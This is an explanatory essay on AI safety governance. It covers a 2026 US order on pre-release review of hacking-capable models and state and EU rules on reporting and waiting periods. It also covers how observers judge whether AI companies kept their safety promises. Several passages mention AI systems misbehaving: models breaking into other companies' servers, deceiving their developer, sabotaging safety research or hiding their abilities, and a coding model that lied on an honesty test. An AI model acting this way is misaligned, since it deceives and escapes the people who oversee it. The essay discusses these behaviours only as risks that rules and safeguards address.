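The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack and a framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, uses the process to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it for "up to 30 days" before the planned early release to "trusted partners", and help choose those partners.

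The 30 days are therefore a maximum access window. A developer that handed over its model for two days would still comply with the order. The order doesn't restrict how the company's own staff use the model in the meantime, and it gives officials no power to stop the release, whatever they find. Under one clause, nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. Hacking ability is the only criterion for selecting models for review, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

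OpenAI said within days that it would comply (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). Later that month, the government made a more demanding request. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman told staff on 24 June that officials wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners. During this preview, the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The request came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. Stan calls it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

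An access window of up to 30 days ends automatically, whereas a customer who isn't on an approval list has to wait until an official acts. The request also came more than five weeks before the framework was due, so there were no finished rules for who got access or when the preview should end. OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but a White House request about national security would have been difficult to turn down.

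### Secret criteria

Officials finished the framework on 1 August and did not publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House previewed it to selected technology companies but generally left out smaller and open-source developers. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the White House to ask for the framework's release. They argue that secrecy entrenches the biggest companies while everyone else has to work without knowing what the framework says.

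There is a good security argument for keeping the tests secret. A published set of hacking tasks would show foreign governments which attacks the NSA can recognise and which weaknesses it worries about. Developers could also train on the tasks, or adjust a model until it scored just below the threshold.

But this argument applies to the tests and the threshold much more than to the procedure. The order requires the benchmarking to be classified, but not the voluntary framework. The government could publish how a developer applies, how long officials normally keep a model, who chooses the trusted partners and what happens after a bad result, without disclosing any of the test tasks. This would help small companies plan their launches. It would also help developers that release their weights for anyone to download, since they can't give trusted partners a head start once the files are online.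 Outsiders would benefit too, because if a company announces today that its model has been through federal review, they can't tell whether officials had it for 30 days or for three.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

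1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop it from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

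This structure is sensible, and parts of it already existed. OpenAI, for example, has had a board safety committee since 2024. The external auditor is the most useful addition for checking a review window, but the auditor reports to the board, and press accounts of the accord mention no duty to publish the findings. They also mention no deadline for creating the layers and no penalty for companies that never do.

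The accord creates no new legal requirements, though its text leaves open the possibility of later laws or regulations. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated the companies as having accepted responsibility for safety.

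### Legal deadlines for publishing and reporting

State and European rules are more specific, but they mostly set deadlines for documents and leave the length of any review window to the developer.

The EU's Code of Practice gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, but it sets firmer rules for reporting. Developers that sign it must show their safety framework to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, and normally file a report on each new model by the time they put it on the market. The public receives only summaries, and only where publishing them is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. After a serious incident, a first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a major cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

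California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives the public more information. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish their full safety framework, apart from permitted redactions. By the day they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They can do this in a system card, which developers customarily published before the law required these disclosures.

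The law requires a summary rather than a list of every test, so a company could still leave out some failures. A separate clause forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should deter the worst omissions. Companies may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security or public safety. They must describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of material they cut and why. They must also keep the full version for five years, which would let investigators compare it with the public text.

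These public reports are due only when a developer makes a model available to others. For models in internal use, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. A company could therefore use a model internally for a year and comply with SB 53 without the public learning how its safety review went.

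Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 along with amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53, according to Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes how the amendments cut the largest fines to a tenth of their original size. The maximums are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Failing to file a required disclosure costs $1,000 a day, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*.

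| Rule | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Who receives the report | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office | None under the Code; under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone may be about to die or suffer serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public authority in the 24-hour cases | $1 million per violation |
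| RAISE Act | 72 hours | A new state office | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York's deadline is a fifth of California's usual one and harder to postpone. In California, the clock starts when the developer discovers the incident. In New York, it starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A company therefore can't delay the deadline by leaving its investigation unfinished. OpenAI's own target of six business days, by contrast, applies to cases that are ready to disclose.

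But a deadline applies only to incidents that meet the law's definition. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. If a model broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone, that might not count either, unless the model caused catastrophic harm or deceived its own developer in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. Several of the break-ins that developers disclosed in 2026 could fall outside this definition.

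### When a company breaks its own policy

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. Failing to comply with it carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, under the clause reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. If a company promises in its framework to hold every new model for 30 days and releases one on day 20, it has broken California law, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

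It therefore matters where a company writes down its promise. Amodei announced Anthropic's 14-day wait in an essay. Unless Anthropic adds the wait to its framework, ending it on day nine would probably not violate this clause. Claiming afterwards to have waited the full 14 days might still be illegal under SB 53, as a false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

A company can also change its framework, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. Suppose a company shortens its hold from 30 days to five on 1 June, releases a model on 6 June and publishes the new framework on 30 June. It seems to have complied with the law throughout, although on release day the public believed the longer hold still applied. The report due at release must describe the steps the company took to fulfil its framework, so a careful reader might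 notice the discrepancy. Requiring companies to publish changes before relying on them would close this gap.

The penalty is also small. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the law's threshold for a large company, takes in $1 million in under 18 hours. The fine alone is therefore unlikely to hold back a company racing a rival.

Another drawback is that a precise promise creates more legal risk than a vague one, because the law enforces what a company has written. A company can easily breach "We will hold each model for 30 days", but it is almost impossible to breach "we will allow appropriate time for testing". Lawyers reviewing a framework will notice this. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, and praises it for holding developers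 to their safety commitments. That argument is fair, but it applies only when the commitments are specific enough to be breached.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so a watchdog group can complain but can't sue under this clause. The Attorney General will often need evidence from inside the company. SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks when they report a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable superior. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The protection does not list outside evaluators as recipients, so it would not clearly have helped an OpenAI researcher in trouble for what he told METR. An employee who sees colleagues using a blocked model has firmer legal protection when reporting it to the state than when telling an outside evaluator.

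Little official information is available yet about how California has used these powers. The state's first annual summaries of incident and whistleblower reports are due from January 2027. Both will be anonymised, so readers may learn how many reports the state reviewed but not which companies they concerned.

### Who has to be audited

SB 53 requires a company to describe how it uses outsiders to assess risk, but doesn't require an independent audit of whether the company followed its framework. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that by mid-September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom had signed separate bills relating to independent audits.

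Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits begin in 2028, so a company could release several generations of models before its first audit.

In an annual audit, the auditor can easily confirm that a company published its framework and filed its reports on time. But the auditor can reconstruct who used a model during a particular fortnight months earlier only if the company kept detailed logs.

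The EU has no equivalent yearly audit of a developer's promises, though the Code requires outside evaluations of many models. The European Commission can demand documents from developers and run its own evaluations of their models. Since August 2026, it has also been able to impose the fines in the table on developers that breach the AI Act, which binds them whether or not they signed the Code.

California may soon put evaluators inside AI companies under AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which state lawmakers introduced on 7 December 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, summarises it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement". The bill would also lower the threshold for covered models to 10^25 operations and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. Two advocacy groups, Secure AI Project and Encode AI, are co-sponsoring it, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's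 *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). An evaluator required by law would be much harder for a company to dismiss than METR is for Anthropic.

### A waiting period in law: SB 27

The second California bill, SB 27, would impose a waiting period directly. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that State Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta presented it on the same day. Bonta's department is co-sponsoring both bills, so the official who would enforce them has already backed them publicly.

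The wait would apply to "very large" developers, those that have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations and spent over $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past year. After the last change to a model's weights, such a developer could keep training the model, evaluate it, sell it, and use it for safety and security. It could not use the model to automate frontier AI research, or use the model's output to materially improve its architectures or training methods. The second ban would cover some of the indirect uses that an audit of Anthropic's 14-day wait could miss. Customers' research would be exempt. Lifland and colleagues, who support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors, worry that startups could do research with the newest models and that the results would reach the developers.

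The bill leaves blank both the length of the wait and the cap on the share of compute that developers may spend on frontier research. Both requirements would start on 1 April 2027, less than three months after the legislative session begins in earnest. Lifland and colleagues call that very fast for a legislature but possibly too late, because they expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027.

Their main objection to the text is that it exempts models trained with 10^25 operations or fewer. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute, so a small model trained today may be better at research than a larger one from several months ago. A company that has to wait to use its newest large model could use a new small one instead.

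The exemption for models trained below the compute limit matters more when the wait is longer. Suppose the best permitted model took 10^26 operations to train, ten times the limit. A new exempt model overtakes it only if progress during the wait is worth at least a tenfold increase in compute. That much progress is very unlikely in 14 days but much more plausible over nine months, the delay that Lifland and colleagues proposed in August, particularly if the exempt model is trained on a larger model's answers. The exemption therefore most weakens long waits, which would otherwise slow development the most. Its effect also grows over time, because the limit stays fixed while training methods improve.

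Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption for small models. The usual reason for such an exemption is to spare small companies, but the $1 billion test already does that. Removing it entirely would make the largest developers track every minor model they train, including simple filters and classifiers. Covering small models only if they are good at AI research would be less burdensome, but someone would have to measure that ability.

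Developers' reports on their capabilities and use of compute would not need independent verification until October 2028, 18 months after the wait begins, and the regulator would be unable to audit them before then. The fines would be heavier than under SB 53, up to $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, for each day of each violation. A company that used a blocked model throughout a 60-day wait would face a maximum fine of at least $60 million. The bill also leaves the revenue percentage blank, though it will determine whether the fines deter the largest companies.

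### Putting the laws into practice

Regulators still have to decide what much of this wording means. Singer, Bateman and colleagues examined these choices for SB 53 in *Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, November 2026). They describe the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies a way to verify the companies' claims. They consider it a critical first step but want California to build up its capacity for evaluation and get enough information about serious incidents.

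Which companies the law should cover remains an open question. SB 53 uses training compute and revenue, but both can become poor criteria as methods improve. California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to these definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether people outside the company could verify that a model is covered, which few voluntary commitments would allow.

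Regulators also have to decide how to triage incident reports. If companies report every odd action by an AI agent, the Office of Emergency Services could receive far more reports than its staff can investigate. If it sets the reporting threshold too high, it may learn of a pattern of smaller failures only after one causes serious harm.

The most important choice for review windows is how detailed a framework has to be. SB 53 requires each company's framework to describe how the company reviews its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses it extensively internally, but not to specify how many days the review takes, which checkpoint it covers or who can end it. If California accepted general descriptions, the Attorney General would have little to enforce. Requiring those three details would still let companies choose their own windows, but a court could tell whether they had kept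 to them.

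## How outside observers judge whether a promise was kept

Few disputes over AI companies' promises reach a court. Journalists, researchers and campaign groups do most of the judging, by comparing what a company wrote with what it then did. They often reach different conclusions from the same facts, usually because each has checked a slightly different version of the promise.

### From a promise to a verdict

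An observer can avoid much of this confusion by working in a fixed order:

1. Save the original wording with its date, preferably in a public web archive, because companies edit and replace their policies.
2. Turn the wording into a test: who must do what, by which date, and what evidence would settle it.
3. Gather the evidence, noting what exists only inside the company.
4. Ask the company for its account, and give it a deadline to reply.
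5. Choose a verdict: kept, late, broken or cannot tell.

The observer should write down what would count as keeping the promise before looking at the evidence. Otherwise, it is too easy to pick the interpretation that produces the more interesting verdict.

A company that promises a report by 1 June and publishes it on 10 June is nine days late, but readers still get the report. A promise to wait can't be kept late in this way. If a company promises to keep a model out of research until 15 March but starts using it on 10 March, it has broken the promise and can't undo that afterwards.

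Observers also need to date their verdicts, because a verdict can change. If a report is still unpublished the day after the deadline, the promise counts as broken, but if the company publishes the report a month later, the verdict changes to late. If the company rewrites the promise in the meantime, observers can judge it by the wording in force on the due date and record the change separately.

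### The UK's disputed early access

Outside observers may be unable to establish what was promised. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Rishi Sunak, then the UK's prime minister, announced a "landmark agreement" under which governments and AI companies would work together to test new models before release. The government's press release described a weaker statement, in which both sides recognised that they had a role in testing the next generation of models, before and after deployment. Nobody has published the terms of the agreement, and there may never have been any in writing.

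In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading companies had not given the UK institute access to new models before release. Whether they broke a promise depends on which wording of the commitment an observer uses. If each company agreed to hand over every new frontier model before launch, a single release without access was a breach. If the companies agreed only to collaborate on testing, some of it before release and some after, a company that had shared one model might have done enough, and it could not have missed a deadline because the agreement set none.

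The best argument for a breach is that the companies did not dispute making such an agreement when journalists asked. If it didn't exist, they had an obvious reason to say so. But the "agreement" may have been little more than a summit session on safety testing, which ministers and executives left with different impressions.

Outside observers cannot tell whether the companies kept their promise, because the text of the promise is missing, though the companies clearly fell short of what Sunak had led the public to expect. Better evidence about who got access wouldn't change this.

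### xAI's three months

Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the Grok models, put its promise in writing. On 10 February 2025, the deadline for the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul, xAI had only a draft, in which it wrote, "We plan to release an updated version of this policy within three months" (xAI, 2025).

The wording of the promise lets observers check whether xAI published an updated version of its framework by 10 May 2025. It did not. On 13 May, *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (Wiggers, 2025) reported that the company had missed its own deadline, as the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had pointed out. The company had not acknowledged the lapse. xAI's revised framework is dated 20 August 2025, 102 days after the deadline.

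The delay can also be counted from other dates. A second copy of the draft, which xAI labelled 20 February, contains the same sentence. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, The Midas Project's own account by Gallagher, puts the delay at six months because it counts from the Seoul deadline.

| Promise | Due date | Days late on 20 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Update within three months of the first draft | 10 May 2025 | 102 |
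| Update within three months of the second draft | 20 May 2025 | 92 |
| Safety framework by the summit in France | 10 February 2025 | 191 |

The best measure of how late xAI was by its own promise is 102 days. If reissuing a draft reset the deadline, a company could postpone any deadline just by redating the draft. The count of 191 days measures lateness against the Seoul commitment and assumes that the February draft was too incomplete to satisfy it. That assumption is reasonable because Gallagher says the draft consisted largely of placeholders.

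Most readers would take a sentence with a date in a safety policy as a commitment, even if it begins "we plan to", so "late by 102 days" seems right, with a note about the wording. A lawyer for xAI might object that "we plan to" expresses an intention and that plans change. On that reading, xAI would have broken the commitment only if it never intended to meet it, which no outsider could establish.

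In July, while the update was overdue, xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, according to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025). An update in May might not have prevented this, because the draft applied only to future systems "not currently in development".

Publishing the framework didn't settle whether it was any good. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* complains that the company dropped the draft's evaluation thresholds. But Gallagher describes one clear threshold in the August version: xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. The two critics may have meant different kinds of threshold.

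A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9% on MASK, above the framework's threshold. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Unless the framework contained that exception on the day of release, observers should judge the promise broken. Gallagher adds that loss of control is arguably a greater risk in a model that acts on its own than in one that chats. xAI has since replaced the framework at least twice. In the December version, xAI (2025) declared that it complies with California's law, and a later version (xAI, 2026) took effect on 30 June. Anyone checking the August promise therefore needs a saved copy of the August version.

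Researchers can check whether thousands of promises were kept on time if the promises take the same form and a public register records the dates. US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a government website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of finishing the main data collection. In a 2020 paper in *The Lancet*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre examined 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors reported results on time for 40.9% of the trials, late for 22.9%, and not at all for the remaining 36.2%. The median trial took 424 days to report, 59 more than the law allows. The researchers didn't need anyone's cooperation, because the register showed when each trial had ended. No such register shows when AI companies finish training their models.

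### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing deadline

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card (Google's term for a system card). It published a short card 22 days later, on 16 April, that had only a brief section on safety tests. A 17-page version with specific evaluations followed on 28 April, 34 days after the release.

While the model card was still missing, Fortune (2025) reported that Google was reneging on its 2023 promise to the White House to publish reports on major new models. In an August open letter published by the activist group PauseAI, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of violating its Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

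In April, Google defended itself by saying that the March release was "experimental" and that a card would follow once the model was generally available. General availability came in June, so by that reading the card was early. But the March release was public despite its label, since people outside the company could already use the model and Google was promoting it as the most capable yet.

The accusation has a weakness, because neither promise includes a date. Companies customarily publish these reports on release day, and by that standard Google was 22 days late with a thin report and 34 days late with a useful one. But the promises as written required only a report, which Google eventually published. It is therefore more accurate to say that Google was late by custom, with no written deadline, than to call the delay a "breach of trust".

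The lawmakers also objected that Google had mentioned external testers without disclosing whether the UK institute was among them. Google later told *Time* that the institute had received the model only after its release. The Seoul text is loosely worded on this point too. Companies are to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks, so a company could comply by explaining that it had involved no government.

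### Anthropic's three days

When Anthropic announced a revised Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it disclosed that it had completed a set of evaluations three days late. The previous policy required them at least every three months. Anthropic said it had used the extra days to improve the tests and that the delay posed minimal risk.

The verdict of "late by three days" depends entirely on the company's word, because the schedule and test records were internal and no outsider could have discovered the delay. An assessor who only counts admitted breaches will therefore rank a company that checks its own compliance below one that doesn't. Recording who discovered each breach would help correct this.

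Anthropic also changed the rule so that it could go six months without a new assessment instead of three. More time can produce better tests, and three months may well have been too short. But a three-day overrun is easy to forgive, and doubling the interval made another one much less likely.

### Scoring 16 companies at once

Checking one promise properly takes hours, so researchers who compare many companies use a rubric, a list of questions with a rule for scoring each answer. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* used a rubric of 30 yes-or-no indicators to score 16 companies on the eight commitments of 2023. The scores were based only on what the companies had disclosed about themselves by the end of 2024, not on leaks or press reports.

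The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3% (25 of 30 points), and Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies.

Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. If both had flipped a coin for each point, they would have agreed on about 50%, so their agreement was roughly halfway between chance and perfect. The whole team then discussed the 117 disputed scores. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to vague commitments, such as one to "protect children". They gave Meta that point because it works with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

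A single judgement can change the results. The average score for protecting model weights against theft is 17% in the abstract but 22.9% in the results. The difference comes from Palantir, a data analysis company. The text lists it as scoring nothing, while the published score sheet gives it all three points. With 48 points available for that commitment, those three points raise the average from 16.7% to 22.9%.

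### What a zero means

Under this rubric, a company gets a zero if it broke a commitment or if it kept the commitment but published nothing about it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required the companies to publish anything. That commitment accounts for 40 of the roughly 224 zeros on the score sheet, and in those cases a missing document is close to a broken promise. The other zeros, more than four-fifths of the total, mean only that the researchers found no adequate evidence.

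How much an observer should read into silence depends on how often companies that keep such a promise publish the proof. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 70% chance that a company has kept a promise, and that a company that broke it would publish nothing. Then

P(kept | silence) = 0.7 × (1 − d) / (0.7 × (1 − d) + 0.3)

where d is the share of promise-keeping companies that publish evidence. If only 40% do, silence lowers the chance that the company kept its promise from 70% to about 58%. If 95% do, silence lowers it to about 10%. The absence of a system card is therefore damning, because companies that have run their tests usually publish one. Silence about defences against theft means much less, since a careful company might keep them secret.

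Some points are also too easy to earn. The highest average, 92.2%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them, but many companies got full marks because they made no models of that kind. A company can earn a point by describing a practice that its staff ignore. The 53% average therefore measures what companies had documented, and the share of commitments they actually kept could be higher or lower.

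The researchers acknowledge that companies may have done more than they disclosed, but consider it fair to judge them on public evidence because the promises were public and high-profile. They also rejected some companies' claims of compliance. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by releasing material about its models, but the researchers required sharing beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws, but did not specify that it covered AI systems. The researchers recommend that companies publish a report a few months after making a commitment, listing what they did to meet each part. They single out Anthropic's web page tracking its commitments as a good example.

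### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The most prominent regular assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the July edition, the institute collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the areas.

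| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

These grades measure how good a company's safety practices look, not whether it kept its promises. Mistral and DeepSeek both received failing grades, though only Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments. A company can also keep every promise and still get a poor grade because it promised so little.

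The reverse problem arises when a company withdraws a promise. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. A company that drops such a pledge before its models reach the threshold hasn't broken it, but the public still loses the protection. The index shows this loss better than a list of kept and broken promises does.

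The institute concedes that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It also has to assume official reports are truthful. Not answering the survey can hurt a company's score in two ways, because the answers supply evidence and answering is itself one of the 37 indicators. xAI, which had answered for every edition since the first, didn't answer this time and fell from fourth place to seventh. Readers can't tell how much of the fall reflects xAI's conduct rather than its reduced disclosure.

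Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises developers who release their models' weights, since their customers decide which safety controls to add (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). This objection is fair for indicators of how well a company guards its own product, but it doesn't explain a missing safety framework, which Mistral can publish whether or not it releases its weights.

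Axios noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. One of them, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, which tests opinion more than conduct. The institute says it chose panellists for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but it keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't check whether a few harsh graders lowered a company's grade.

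Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies, and that taking part "shows that they care". Other companies have barely engaged with the details. The American Bazaar reported in December 2025 that Google DeepMind had responded to the previous edition by promising to keep improving safety as its models advanced, and that xAI had sent what appeared to be an automatic message dismissing "legacy media". Neither disputed a particular score.

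### Trackers of the Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they had a deadline, which ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives as 10 February 2025. Observers could check whether each company had published a safety framework by then.

The plainest record is METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists the companies that have published a policy, followed by signatories that have not. By December 2025, when METR compared the policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, four more companies had joined the original 16 signatories, and 12 companies had published policies, the same 12 as on the earlier list. Ten of those 12 were original signatories, so six of the companies that signed in Seoul still had no published policy ten months after the deadline.

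One of the six was Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The Future of Life Institute found that the company still had no published framework in June 2026, nearly 16 months after the deadline. Observers can easily judge this promise broken because the promise, the deadline and the lack of a published framework are all clear.

The Midas Project asked the harder question of whether each company had fulfilled every part of the commitment. In a press release on 19 February 2025, it reported that ten of the 16 had not (The Midas Project, 2025). Six companies got an F, and the best grade was a B-, for Anthropic. Meta appears on METR's list because it had published a framework, but the Midas Project counted it among the ten that fell short.

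METR's record is harder to dispute, but a company could satisfy it with an almost empty document, and xAI's February draft came close to that. The Midas Project's grades take account of quality, but they depend on its own opinion of what a good framework contains. A reader who sees only "ten of 16 failed" could easily conclude that ten companies had published nothing.

### When the company decides whether its promise applies

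The Midas Project also posts changes to companies' policies, and possible breaches of them, on a dashboard called Watchtower. One of its cases from 2026 concerns Google's safety framework, which requires new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". On 12 February, Google released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro.

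Gallagher writes that when the group asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further safety evaluations before the launch. A week after the launch, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had been running on that model all along.

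It is hard to believe that such a jump in the score was immaterial. But the framework, as Gallagher quotes it, commits Google to carrying out evaluations, while the group asked whether Google had published any. If the spokesperson's second answer was true, the company may have kept its promise without showing anyone the results, so the verdict on the evaluations is "cannot tell". The change in Google's answer is still worth recording, because it gives observers a reason to ask for more than a statement next time.

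Conditions like Google's put pressure on the people who interpret them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original scaling policy, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, since finding them could have forced a costly slowdown. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. An outsider who checks only whether a company acted after crossing a threshold won't notice if the company wrongly persuaded itself that it hadn't crossed one.

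Observers also have to check which document contains a promise. Just before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy, with risk tiers that have no binding safeguards attached, so the law does not cover the more detailed promises.

### The complaint against OpenAI under SB 53

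In February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it. The law requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, describes the dispute as a possible first test of the law.

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first model that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's framework requires models with that rating to have safeguards against deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The group said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing the model.

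OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said in the safety report published with the model that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement.

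Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove its model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone. OpenAI admits it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

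OpenAI therefore needs to be right about both the wording and the model. Courts often read an ambiguous contract term against the party that wrote it, and observers could apply the same rule here, since OpenAI wrote the framework and could have clarified it before the release. By that rule, the safeguards were due, and OpenAI broke its promise if it left them out. An observer who accepts OpenAI's reading of the wording still can't confirm that the model lacked long-range autonomy, so the verdict becomes "cannot tell".

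California's Attorney General has the power to settle the matter, but the office told Fortune that it could not comment on investigations or confirm whether one existed. No public ruling is known. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little of companies. OpenAI could have avoided most of the argument by publishing its clarification a month before the model. Because they came out together, even an honest explanation looked as though it had been written to fit the result.
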